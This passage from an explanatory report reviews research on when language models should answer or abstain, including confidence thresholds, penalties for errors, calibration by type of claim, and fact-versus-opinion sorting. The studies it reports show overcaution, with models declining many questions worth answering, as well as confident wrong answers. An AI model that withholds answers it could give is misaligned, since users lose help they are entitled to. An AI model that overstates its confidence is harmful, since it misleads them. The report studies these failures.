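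Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right but only 20.8% wrong, because it declined most of the questions. If each right answer earned a point and each mistake lost one, GPT-5-mini would score about −5 per 100 questions and o4-mini about −56. When the prompt told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% to 20.2%, so its lower accuracy in the first test came from caution rather than from knowing less.

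Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", which states the scoring rule in the question. A model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and avoid guessing when they do, without losing marks for either choice.

### Stating the cost of an error

In February 2026, four leading models were tested on SimpleQA under four scoring rules. Three of the rules deducted 1, 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer, and the prompts told the model to abstain if its chance of being right was below 50%, 75% or 90%, respectively. The table shows the average score per question, where abstaining every time scores 0. Moon quotes the results for the two highest penalties.

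| Model | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

The models abstained more as the threshold rose, and their scores improved when the prompt stated a penalty of 1. Grok 4's answers to the plain questions would have scored only 0.02 under that penalty, compared with 0.22 when the prompt stated it.

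At penalties of 3 and 9, though, all four models would have scored higher by declining every question. With a penalty of 9, a well-calibrated model that followed the threshold would get fewer than 10% of its answers wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score at that penalty, but a score of −1.01 means it got at least 11% of the questions wrong, with declined questions included in the total. It may have been overconfident or ignored the threshold, but we can't tell from the score which.

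The researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. This simple check raised Gemini 3 Pro's score at penalty 1 from 0.46 to 0.55, but it lowered the model's accuracy on the plain questions from 71% to 61%, so a developer who judged only by accuracy would leave the check out.

Wang and colleagues found that models reacted much less to penalties. They tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, on school maths problems, graduate-level science questions and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. Even when the penalty for a wrong answer was 100, the models answered almost everything. Telling them to abstain if their confidence was too low changed almost nothing.

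The prompts may explain part of the difference. Kalai and colleagues gave the models the threshold, while Wang and colleagues gave only the penalty and left each model to work out that a penalty of 10 requires 91% confidence. Their prompt also told the model to "provide your best answer", which a model could easily take as an instruction to answer rather than abstain.

### Do models compare their confidence with the threshold?

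To look more closely at how a model uses a threshold, Kumaran and colleagues asked GPT-4o their 1,000 four-option questions at eleven confidence thresholds, from 0% to 100%. The prompt told the model to rate its confidence silently, then answer if the rating was above the threshold and otherwise choose a fifth option, to abstain. The researchers had already estimated the model's confidence in each answer from the probabilities it gave the four options when it couldn't abstain.

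Both the threshold and GPT-4o's confidence strongly affected whether it answered. We can use the formula the researchers fitted to its decisions to calculate the confidence level at which it was as likely to answer as to abstain.

| Threshold in the prompt | Confidence at which GPT-4o answered half the time |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 60% |
| 50% | About 82% |
| 80% | About 99% |

GPT-4o's own threshold rose by only about 39 points when the prompt's threshold rose by 70. The model was also too cautious throughout. Moon notes that it abstained on 47% of the questions when the prompt's threshold was 10%. It should have answered all of them, because even a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time.

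This is the opposite of the mistake that the four leading models made on SimpleQA. One reason may be that the fifth option meant asking an all-knowing model for advice, which sounds more useful than giving no answer. Other models weighed the threshold differently. Under an exact rule, one extra point of confidence would offset a one-point increase in the threshold. It offset 1.8 points in GPT-4o, about 1 in DeepSeek's model and 0.66 in Google's Gemma 3 27B.

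With GPT-4o's prompt, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt, and chose one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. The result therefore shows that Gemma can respond to a threshold, but not that it would do so with any wording a developer might use.

A model could fail these tests because it misjudges its confidence or because it doesn't compare that confidence with the threshold. Moon tried to separate the two causes by telling the model the probability that its answer was correct. The prompt showed the model its own earlier answer, that probability and a threshold, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. If the probability is 70%, the model should give the answer at a threshold of 50% and abstain at 90%.

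Moon ran this test on 12 versions of four small open models, which anyone can download and run. When the threshold rose from 50% to 90%, the chance of giving the answer fell by only about 4 percentage points more in cases where the decision should have changed than in cases where it shouldn't. For a model that followed the rule exactly, the difference would be 100 points. Some of the models gave their own opinion of the answer about as much weight as the stated probability, so the test doesn't perfectly isolate how well they compare that probability with the threshold. The models did better, averaging 18 points, when the prompt described an imaginary quiz question without giving its text.

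Two somewhat larger open models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 46 and 31 on the version with real questions. But when they had to decide whether to answer questions themselves, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstentions by only about 3 points. A model that can compare two numbers in a prompt may still not compare its own confidence with a threshold.

### Abstaining more without following the threshold

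Moon also gave the 12 versions ordinary trivia questions, using the same wording for the threshold as Kalai and colleagues. At a threshold of 75%, the versions abstained on 20% of the questions on average. Moon then added a line telling them to reply with only their answer or with "I abstain", and abstention rose to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points.

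Without the line offering the option to abstain, the higher threshold made the models abstain 5.5 points less often, when it should have made them abstain more. Adding the line raised abstention from 4% to 54% even when there was no threshold, so the models were reacting mainly to being offered the option.

The models withheld many answers that were worth giving, which isn't apparent from the 91% alone. At a threshold of 50%, where a mistake loses one point, they answered just 7% of the questions and got 82% of those right, earning about 5 points per 100 questions. A rule based on better-calibrated estimates of the same models' confidence answered 46% of the questions, got 71% of those right and earned about 18 points.

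High abstention can also hide inconsistency. With the original wording, the 12 versions declined an average of 13.5% of questions at one threshold but answered them at a higher one, and the worst did so on 40%. Adding the "I abstain" line cut the average to 2%, but largely because a model that almost never answers has few chances to contradict itself. Moon therefore recommends reporting how often a model abstains, whether its decisions follow the threshold and which questions it answers.

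### Why the experiments disagree

| Study | What the prompt stated | Models | Effect of higher stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues | Threshold and credit for abstaining | Four leading models | More abstention, but still too many wrong answers |
| Wang and colleagues | Penalty | Ten models of various sizes | Almost no change |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Threshold | GPT-4o and three open models | More abstention, though GPT-4o abstained too readily |
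| Moon | Threshold and credit for abstaining | Mostly small open models | Little change, sometimes in the wrong direction |

Wording is clearly one reason for the different results. Moon expressed the same 75% threshold in several ways, and average abstention was 10% with one paraphrase and 35% with another. Telling the models to say "I don't know" if they didn't know, without giving a threshold, produced 55% abstention. Moon also cites a study by Kim and Jung (2026), *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, in which an instruction to abstain had more effect than the size of the penalty.

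How much a model responds to the threshold also depends on the model. Moon tried the wording from Kalai and colleagues on four small open models, using 200 questions from a revised version of SimpleQA. Unlike the leading models, none of them abstained detectably more at a 90% confidence threshold than at 75%. Two larger open models, with 32 billion parameters each, also barely responded to the threshold, so size alone doesn't seem to be enough. One of them, OLMo 2 32B, still earned 0.33 points per trivia question at a penalty of 3. It was good at choosing which questions to decline, but it declined about the same number whatever the threshold.

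A reward for abstaining may also influence models more than a penalty for mistakes, although the two are mathematically equivalent. According to Moon, *I-CALM* (Zong and colleagues, 2026) found that models were far more sensitive to the reward. Moon suggests that whether abstaining earns any reward matters more than the size of the reward. That would fit the finding that models respond to being allowed to abstain but not to the threshold.

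Researchers also count abstentions differently. Some replies express so much doubt that one grader treats them as refusals and another as answers. For one of the models Moon tested, an AI grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions, while a program that searched the first sentence for phrases such as "I don't know" counted 1%. The choice of counting method could easily explain a difference of a few points between studies.

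Splitting up the task is a promising approach. Moon reports that in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025), Cheng-Kuang Wu and colleagues got better decisions from a model when it answered, estimated its confidence and calculated the expected score in separate steps.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

A developer can also have ordinary software apply the threshold. The model produces an answer and a confidence, and the program shows the answer only if the confidence is above the threshold, so raising the threshold can never increase the number of answers shown.

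Wang and colleagues calculated how models would have scored if a program had applied the right threshold to their stated confidence. They divided each score by the penalty plus one so that they could average results across different penalties. On this scale, a model that always abstains scores 0, and one that is always wrong scores close to −1 when penalties are high. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, applying the threshold would have raised GPT-5-nano's score from −0.69 to almost 0 and GPT-5-mini's from −0.54 to −0.09.

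These are large gains, but most of GPT-5-nano's came from withholding answers. Its stated confidence averaged 51%, far below the required 91% or more, so the program would have withheld nearly all of them. All ten models would still have scored below 0 on this test. Qwen3-Next had the second-worst score under the rule, −0.37, because the program can't withhold wrong answers when the stated confidence is very high. The model's stated confidence averaged 94% and was typically about 82 points away from its accuracy.

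The rule can lower a model's score when the model is underconfident. On the school maths problems, GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averaged 81%, although it scored about as well as GPT-5-mini, whose confidence averaged 98%. Over the full range of penalties, applying the rule would have slightly lowered GPT-5-nano's score, because the program would have withheld too many correct answers.

So the developer has to correct the confidence first. Moon asked each model whether its answer was true or false, then used questions with known answers to work out how often answers at each confidence level were right. At a penalty of 3, OLMo 3 7B lost 0.89 points per question with its uncorrected confidence. Correcting it with 100 of these questions reduced the loss to 0.04, and using 200 produced a gain of 0.02. Using all 2,540 raised the gain only to 0.04, so a few hundred questions may be enough when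 they resemble the ones users will ask.

The correction transferred poorly to other questions. When Moon based it on one trivia set, TriviaQA, and applied it to another, PopQA, the program gave too many wrong answers at a 75% threshold and scored worse than if it had always abstained. With the sets swapped, it was too cautious. If even two sets of trivia need separate corrections, a developer shouldn't use film questions to correct confidence about medicine. This is a practical reason to sort claims by type, even if every type has the same threshold.

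### Training a model to follow a threshold

Training could make the extra software unnecessary. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on about 2,300 trivia questions, with examples of when to answer and when to say "I don't know" at confidence thresholds of 50% and 90%. Afterwards, the model answered 31% of new questions at the 50% threshold and none at the 90% threshold. It answered only 17% at a threshold of 30%, which wasn't in its training, although it should have answered more than at 50%.

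The training examples may partly explain this. At the 90% threshold, answering was the right response to only about 3% of the training questions, so the model could do well by learning to always abstain at that threshold. A second version, trained at 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, behaved much more consistently. It answered 64% of questions at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%, and almost never answered a question it had declined at a lower threshold.

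Both versions had a serious weakness. When Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, each answered about 93% of questions at a threshold of 75%. Without that line, the first version answered about 1%. A parent in a hurry might well ask for a short reply, and a model like this would then answer many questions it would otherwise have declined.

Other attempts have had mixed results. Moon trained Qwen2.5-7B once, in the same way as the first version, and tested it on 500 questions. Its score at a penalty of 3 rose from −0.05 to 0.09 per question, even though the corresponding 75% threshold wasn't used in training. According to Moon, Mohamadi and colleagues found in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) that one model trained to handle several penalties responded to them only weakly. Separate models trained for one penalty each did better, and at high penalties they beat a threshold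 applied from outside. A developer who needs only a few fixed thresholds, such as one for film trivia and one for drug doses, may therefore have an easier task than one who wants a model to follow any number in the prompt.

### When nobody states the stakes

The models in all four studies were given a penalty or threshold, or at least told to be careful, and wrong answers would not have harmed anyone. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely say how confident an assistant should be. A parent who asks for a dose, for example, won't specify a penalty for a wrong answer. The assistant has to infer from the question that a mistake could be dangerous, and none of these experiments tests whether it can.

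A model could do well on all of these tests and still require no more confidence for a drug dose than for a film's release date. It could also be careful with doses despite doing badly on the tests, if its training had taught it to hedge medical answers. When the developer's software identifies the type of claim and supplies the confidence threshold, the model only has to follow it. An assistant that judges each case for itself must also estimate how serious an error would be.

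Kalai and colleagues suggest testing whether models require more confidence when errors do more harm by asking them ordinary questions without stating a scoring rule, then scoring the answers with penalties that suit each question. They admit that assessing different harms is hard, since someone must decide how many points to deduct for an answer that gives the wrong dose.

Researchers could measure the penalties a model seems to apply instead of choosing penalties themselves. When Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o only to be careful, it applied a 77% confidence threshold, which implies that it treated a wrong answer as about 3.3 times as bad as a right answer is good. If the same measurement gave thresholds of 60% for film dates and 95% for doses, and the prompt didn't mention stakes, the model would be treating a wrong date as 1.5 times as bad as a right one is good, and a wrong dose as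 19 times as bad.

To test whether a model demands more confidence when errors do more harm, researchers would have to compare how often it abstains on questions where it is equally confident. A model that declined 40% of dose questions and 10% of film questions might simply know less about doses. Researchers would also need to check, separately for each subject, how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. If the dose answers it held with 90% confidence were right only 75% of the time, a model that declined many of them might be responding to its lower reliability on doses rather than demanding more confidence for medicine.

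Even if models do treat questions about films and doses differently, they might only be reacting to medical words. Researchers would also need to compare how models respond when the same dose is requested for a novel and for a sick child.

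## Are models equally reliable, and equally frank about doubt, across kinds of claim?

Language models make far more mistakes about some kinds of fact than others, and their wording often gives little sign of the difference. A developer who requires 95% confidence for drug doses therefore needs to know whether answers the model gives with 95% confidence are right as often for doses as for film dates.

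### Why some facts are harder than others

Kalai and colleagues explain part of the difference with a theorem about pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. The theorem covers arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that can't be inferred from a pattern. A pretrained model's error rate on these facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text has no errors.

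The share of facts that a model has seen only once can be used to estimate how often new ones will come up, a method that Kalai and colleagues trace to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher lists 100 birds in a forest, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list. The chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet on the list is about 20%. Likewise, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, about a fifth of the birthdays in further text of the same kind will be new to the model. A model that imitates text will still supply a date for these, because text that begins "She was born on" usually continues with one. A blind guess is wrong 364 times out of 365.

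The exact bound is lower than the share of one-off facts. For birthdays, the corrections come to about 12 percentage points with a million training examples but only 1 point with a billion. Any mismatch between the probabilities the model gives to pieces of text and how often they occur lowers the bound further. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model without any such mismatch can get close to the bound, so the bound is nearly the best possible for such models.

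Capital cities, by contrast, each appear many times in the training text, so the share of one-off facts is about zero. The theorem therefore sets no minimum error rate for capitals, and models do rarely get them wrong.

The theorem doesn't limit a finished assistant, because later training can teach a model to decline questions about obscure birthdays, and a search tool can find some of the answers. It also doesn't explain why models have often invented books and articles, even though people usually mention real publications in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be worse at storing titles than a database.

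How often facts appear in the training text can vary widely within a subject. Einstein's birthday appears in many texts, while an ordinary person's may appear only in an obituary. The training text probably includes the usual dose of a common painkiller thousands of times, but may include a rare drug's dose for premature babies once or never. A single error rate for "medicine" would combine common facts with rare ones.

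### Confidence by subject

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models' forecasts on 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. The events took place in October and November 2025, after the models' training data ended. When the models were more than 90% confident, they should have been wrong less than 10% of the time, but they were wrong between 15% and 32% of the time.

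Claude Opus 4.5 did best overall, but its results varied a lot by subject.

| Subject | Questions | Right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 47 | 79% | 0.187 |
| Sports | 83 | 76% | 0.193 |
| Elections | 24 | 75% | 0.172 |
| Whether someone will mention a given word or topic | 19 | 53% | 0.357 |
| Cryptocurrencies | 11 | 36% | 0.240 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Claude got most of the cryptocurrency questions wrong but scored slightly better than 0.25, so it can't have been very confident in many of its mistakes. It got more of the questions about what people would mention right, about half, but its score of 0.357 means it was often confident and wrong. A confidence threshold would have withheld many of the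 bad forecasts about cryptocurrency, but far fewer of those about mentions.

These groups are small, so four right answers out of 11 are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 15% to 65%. The paper also gives Claude's error rate above 90% confidence as 21% in one table and 30% in another. Nel's overall calibration errors, which run from 12 points for Claude to 40 for GPT-5.2, need even more caution. The models were supposed to give the probability of "yes", but GPT-5.2 gave a figure below 50% only once in 300 questions. It was probably giving its confidence in its own answer, in which case the scoring treated a confident, correct "no" as a serious error.

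In medicine, how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy depends heavily on the model and the task. *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026) tested models for finding mistakes in written scan reports. Some were small models built on BERT, an older kind of language model. Among these, the larger models' confidence differed from their accuracy by only about 3 percentage points on average, while the smallest model's differed by about 17. Like the BERT models, general-purpose Gemma and Llama models mostly gave probabilities near 0% or 100%, but theirs were much less trustworthy.

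Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, tested five open models on general and specialist questions. The models answered the general questions wrongly 34% of the time and the specialist ones 57% of the time, with a gap of at least 21 points in every model. "Specialist" is used loosely, since 34 of the 64 specialist questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. Another 28 covered clinical knowledge and only two covered law. The gap may therefore have as much to do with misconceptions as with expertise, and it is no guide to legal claims.

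### Do models hedge when they are likely to be wrong?

Sadi and colleagues also recorded whether the models hedged without being asked. They used 142 questions, each in a complete version and a version missing a key detail. For example, the incomplete version of a question about which tribe Geronimo led was "Of which tribe was this chief?"

The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Their wording scored 0.56 for separating the two, where chance is 0.5. The researchers counted answers containing "likely" or "generally" as unhedged, so these figures slightly overstate how blunt the models were. Some questions were missing details, but that doesn't explain the lack of hedging, because 78% of the wrong answers to complete questions also had no hedge. When a detail was missing, the models asked for it about a third of the time. Otherwise they mostly guessed,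 and they hedged their wrong guesses only slightly more often than their other mistakes.

Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%. A hedge was therefore a useful warning, but its absence wasn't very reassuring. Withholding every hedged answer would have lowered the error rate only from 44% to 40%.

### Settled, contested and moral questions

Ideally, a model would hedge contested claims and state settled ones flatly. *Hedging and Non-Affirmation* (2025) tested seven models on questions about the human rights of different groups. The researchers expected the models to fully endorse those rights in every answer, but four of them hedged more often for some groups than for others. If the right belongs to everyone, changing the group shouldn't add doubt, so a reader could easily read these hedges as a judgement about the group.

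Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, used an automated search to find kinds of contested question that GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, answered without hedging words. The search found about 12 patterns per run, and nearly all of them held up on 100 new queries. When the team asked GPT-4o mini to describe its own hedging, it gave seven or eight supposed patterns per run, of which fewer than one on average held up. Developers can therefore learn more reliably where a model hedges by testing it than by asking it.

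Whether a model gives a moral verdict can depend on how the question is asked. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on 2,939 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When the prompt asked for a verdict, the models almost always gave one, declining 0.2% of the time with one format and 2.0% with another. When the prompt contained only the story, they gave no verdict 21.0% of the time. They also blamed the storyteller in 9% of cases, compared with 38% when the prompt asked for a verdict first and an explanation second. Another model sorted the free-form replies into categories, and people who checked a sample agreed only 66% of the time, so the 21% is approximate.

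The way someone told the story also affected the verdict. Retelling it in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's usual phrases, changed 24% of the verdicts, while simply asking again changed about 8%. The models sounded slightly more confident about the third-person versions, by about one extra sign of confidence per 1,200 words. No reader would notice that difference, so a user couldn't tell from the wording that a different telling might have reversed the verdict.

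GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict three times in a row for 96% of the stories, but changed 17% of its verdicts when the narration changed. A developer who estimated its confidence by repeating the same question would therefore overestimate it. Nobody can check calibration on most of these dilemmas, but a developer can at least measure how often a verdict stays the same when the story is narrated differently.

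### Does severity make models more open about risk?

In March 2025, Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025) asked four chatbots to explain what words such as "rare" and "common" mean in descriptions of medical risk. *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* reports that the odds of a reply containing no number were 3.25 times as high when the condition was severe, and 4.63 times as high when the question sounded anxious. The models differed widely. GPT-4o gave no number in 93.5% of its replies, compared with 30.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude's figure was 38.5% for severe conditions and 42.8% for anxious questions.

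High stakes are a poor reason for a model to leave out how often a side effect occurs. European guidelines define a "common" side effect as one that affects 1% to 10% of patients, but people on average take the word to mean about 59%. The official definition is just as certain when the side effect is serious. If the model doesn't give the range, a patient frightened by a leaflet that lists one as "common" is left with a badly exaggerated fear.

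The models didn't use the official definition, though. When Jackson and colleagues required a number, the average for "common" ranged from 16.5% for Claude to 65.5% for Gemini 2.0. Giving no number does less harm than giving 65.5%, but looking up the definition would be better.

Newer models respond differently to patients' fears. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* (2026) compared advice to patients with an unruptured brain aneurysm who feared either a rupture or the treatment. GPT-5.4 used 1.35 hedging words per 100 words when the patient feared treatment and 1.03 when the patient feared a rupture. Its answers were about 98 words long, so the difference was roughly one hedging word in every three answers. Claude Opus 4.6 included a disclaimer in more than 93% of answers in both situations, so the presence of a disclaimer can't help a patient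 tell a doubtful recommendation from a solid one.

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues asked models to express given probabilities in words, and found that the subject could affect how well the models did. But the models weren't consistently better or worse at high-stakes subjects, such as cancer and floods, than at low-stakes ones, such as restaurants.

### How an average can hide the problem

Suppose a model reports 90% confidence in 500 claims about dates and 500 medical claims. It is right about 490 of the dates (98%) and 410 of the medical claims (82%). Overall it is right 90% of the time, so it would look perfectly calibrated in a test on the whole set. Yet its confidence is 8 points too low for dates and 8 points too high for medical claims.

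The mistake this causes depends on the threshold. If L is 7, the threshold is 87.5% and the assistant states all 1,000 claims. The dates earn 490 − 70 = 420 points. The medical claims earn 410 points for right answers but lose 630 for 90 errors, a net loss of 220, so the assistant should have withheld them. If L is 19, the threshold is 95% and the assistant withholds everything, including dates that would have earned 300 points.

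The 82% could itself be an average. If half the medical claims are about common drugs and half about rare ones, the model might be right about 96% of the first group and 68% of the second. Correcting its confidence for medicine as a whole would still leave it badly overconfident about rare drugs.

### Correcting confidence for each type

A long answer usually contains claims of several types, so the first step is to split it into single claims. "A chemist discovered the drug in 1928, and a two-year-old's dose is 5 millilitres" contains a date and a dose. A language model can do the splitting, but each claim has to make sense alone. Nobody can check "Don't repeat it within four hours" without knowing which drug "it" is. Small doubts about single claims also add up across an answer. If an answer contains ten claims, each independently 95% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right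 is about 60%.

The developer then uses checked claims to correct the model's confidence, as Moon did, but separately for each type. After that, software can replace the model's 90% with 98% for dates and 82% for medical claims. With a threshold of 95%, the assistant would now state the dates and withhold the medical claims.

Simple replacement doesn't work when types overlap. The year a chemist discovered a drug is both a date and a medical fact, so the developer's figures would give it two confidence levels, 98% and 82%. Multicalibration, a stricter standard, addresses this by requiring confidence to match results, within a small tolerance, for every group on a list, even when groups overlap.

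The usual procedure is to find a group and a confidence level where the reported figure is off by more than the tolerance, perhaps 2 points, shift the confidence of those claims by the size of the error, and repeat. Correcting one group can introduce errors in another, so the same group may need several corrections. The process must end eventually, because each correction lowers the Brier score, which can't fall below zero. In the example with 1,000 claims, correcting the dates and the medical claims lowers the score from 0.0900 to 0.0836.

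Multicalibration guarantees accurate confidence only for the groups the developer lists. A model's confidence could be right on average for dates and for medical claims but wrong for medical dates, unless the developer lists those as a group too.

### Dropping or softening doubtful claims

Even accurate confidence in each claim doesn't control the error rate for whole answers. To address this, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) used conformal prediction, a statistical method that can turn a rough score into a guaranteed error rate. Suppose a developer wants at least 90% of answers to contain no false claims, and has 99 test questions whose answers people can check.

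1. The model answers the 99 questions. Software splits each answer into claims and scores every claim for how reliable it seems.
2. In each answer, the developer finds the false claim with the highest score. Deleting every claim up to that score would leave only true ones. An answer with no false claims gets a zero.
3. The developer sorts these 99 scores from lowest to highest and uses the 90th as the cut-off.
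4. When a user asks a new question, the assistant deletes every claim that scores at or below the cut-off.

This works because the new answer also has a score for its highest-scoring false claim, or zero if it has no false claims. If the new question is of the same kind as the test questions, that score is equally likely to fall anywhere in a ranking of all 100 scores. So there is at least a 90% chance that it is no higher than the cut-off, in which case every false claim is removed.

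The scores don't need to be calibrated. If they are poor, the assistant still meets the 90% target, but only by deleting many true claims. An empty answer also counts as a success because it contains nothing false, so a developer should report how much of each answer remains.

An assistant can make a claim less specific instead of deleting it. "The chemist discovered it on 4 May 1928" could become "The chemist discovered it in 1928" or "in the 1920s", which is more likely to be true and may be all the user needs. This is less useful for a child's dose of medicine, which has to be precise.

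The 90% is also an average, so the assistant could meet the target by giving error-free answers to 98% of film questions and 82% of medical ones. A developer can fix this with a separate cut-off for each type, provided the types don't overlap. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) let the cut-off depend on features of the question, so that the guarantee can also hold within overlapping groups. Their method can also lower the guaranteed probability for an answer when reaching 90% would mean deleting most of it. The user then gets a fuller answer with a weaker guarantee, and someone who needs 90% can ignore that answer.

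### What these corrections require

All of these methods need many checked examples for each type of claim. If a developer tests 50 medical claims and 82% are right, the true figure could easily be 11 points higher or lower. With 500 claims, the margin is about 3 points. Conformal prediction needs at least 99 test questions to guarantee that 99% of answers are error-free, and at least 999 to guarantee 99.9%. With exactly 99, a single false claim with an unusually high score would determine the cut-off. Drug doses, which need some of the strictest thresholds, therefore need some of the largest test sets, and pharmacists would have to check the answers.

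Dividing claims into finer types makes the shortage worse. Ten subjects, three grades of evidence, four kinds of act and four levels of harm produce 480 combinations. A set of 5,000 checked claims would provide about ten for each combination, roughly as many as Nel had for cryptocurrencies.

The questions people ask also change. In the example with common and rare drugs, the model gets about 82% of medical claims right when half the claims concern each kind. If rare drugs make up 80% of the claims, its accuracy falls to about 74%, even though the model hasn't changed. The conformal guarantee has the same weakness, because it assumes that new questions resemble the test questions. Moon's corrections transferred poorly from one set of trivia questions to another, which suggests that even modest changes can matter.

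Finally, software has to identify the type of each claim before it can apply the right correction. Suppose it mistakes 10% of the 500 medical claims for dates, and 10% of the dates for medical claims. The group labelled "dates" then contains 450 real dates, 9 of them wrong, and 50 medical claims, also with 9 wrong. A developer who tested the whole group would find that 96.4% of it was right, so a 95% threshold would let all 50 medical claims through.

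## Who decides what kind of claim a statement is?

A pharmacist could correct that kind of mislabelling, because there is a right answer about which claims are medical. For many other statements, well-informed people disagree about the label. Suppose a developer requires 50% confidence for opinions and 95% for accusations, and an assistant is 85% sure that the treasurer was dishonest about the club's accounts. The assistant can flatly say "The treasurer was dishonest" if that counts as an opinion about someone's character, but not if it counts as an accusation of fraud. People who disagree about the label will therefore disagree about which threshold applies.

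### How well do people tell fact from opinion?

In 2018, Pew Research Center showed 5,035 American adults five factual statements and five opinions about public affairs and asked which were which. *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News* defines a factual statement as one that objective evidence could prove or disprove, whether or not it is true. Most people sorted at least three of the five correctly in each set, but someone guessing would do that in a given set half the time.

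Answers to Pew's survey differed by party. Among Democrats, 89% classed the statement that Barack Obama was born in the United States as factual, compared with 63% of Republicans. Pew had classed the statement that a $15 minimum wage is essential for the economy's health as an opinion, but 37% of Democrats and 17% of Republicans called it factual.

*Fact-opinion differentiation* describes a 2019 survey that reused Pew's ten statements and added two. People sorted 60% of the statements correctly on average, and nearly half of them did no better than chance. If two people each sort 60% correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree only 52% of the time. People with more education and political knowledge made fewer random mistakes but about as many partisan ones.

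Only 26% of respondents recognised that "The Earth is between 5,000 and 10,000 years old" is a factual statement, though a false one. Many of the others may have thought that people who believe it are wrong but entitled to their opinion. If a developer required less confidence for opinions, treating such a statement as an opinion could let an assistant state an obvious falsehood.

Some of the partisan gap comes from people using the question to express support for their side. In *Less Partisan but No More Competent*, Graham and Yair ran four surveys with 10,614 people in the United States and Israel. Some respondents could say whether they agreed with a statement or thought it accurate before they labeled it, which reduced the gap. Graham and Yair estimate that insincere answers normally inflate the gap by 50–60% in the United States and about 30% in Israel. But the labels didn't become more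 accurate, because some people had been giving the correct label for partisan reasons too.

Not every "mistake" in these surveys is clearly a mistake. The statement about the minimum wage is partly a prediction about the economy, which economists can study. Another statement was that the armed group ISIS lost "a significant portion" of its territory in 2017. *Fact-opinion differentiation* counts this as factual but concedes that it is borderline, because people can disagree about what is significant. Pew deliberately included two borderline statements, one of which was that voter fraud has "undermined" American election results. Investigators can count fraudulent votes, but people can still disagree about how many it takes to undermine an election.

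Experts disagree in this way too. The pathologists who recounted the dioxin tumours had to vote, even though they were looking at the same slides.

### Can models do the sorting?

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can distinguish between fact, belief and knowledge. Suppose a user writes, "I believe that goldfish forget everything after three seconds. Do I believe that?" The right answer is yes, even though goldfish have much longer memories, because the question is about what the user believes.

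Models often get such questions wrong. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) describes a published study covering 24 models and 13,000 questions. The models released from May 2024 on were about 91% accurate at checking facts, but they were 34% less likely to acknowledge a user's belief when it was false than when it was true, and tended to correct the user instead. When the belief was someone else's, as in "Mary believes that…", the drop was only 1.6%.

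Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, repeated the test on ten open models with 18 ways of expressing a belief. After "I believe", the models were 28 percentage points less accurate when the belief was false than when it was true. The gap was 50 points after "I vaguely remember", but after "I seriously doubt" the models were 14 points more accurate on false claims. Telling the models not to check the facts raised their accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81%, averaged over four common expressions such as "I think". So the models could often answer the question about the user, but by default they judged whether the claim was true.

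An assistant that confuses whether a user believes a claim with whether the claim is true will apply its threshold to the wrong probability. It should be almost certain both that the user believes the story about goldfish and that the story is false. Similarly, if a doctor uses an assistant to take notes and a patient says, "I believe the tablets are poisoning me," the assistant can record that the patient believes this without hedging, however unlikely the poisoning is.

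Nguyen and Salim used another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to sort the ten models' reasoning into categories. Its labels matched the researchers' own fairly well, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Models may therefore be useful for sorting when people have defined narrow categories for them. However, these experiments didn't ask models to separate facts from opinions, or reports from accusations, and didn't test closed commercial models.

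### Where US law draws the line

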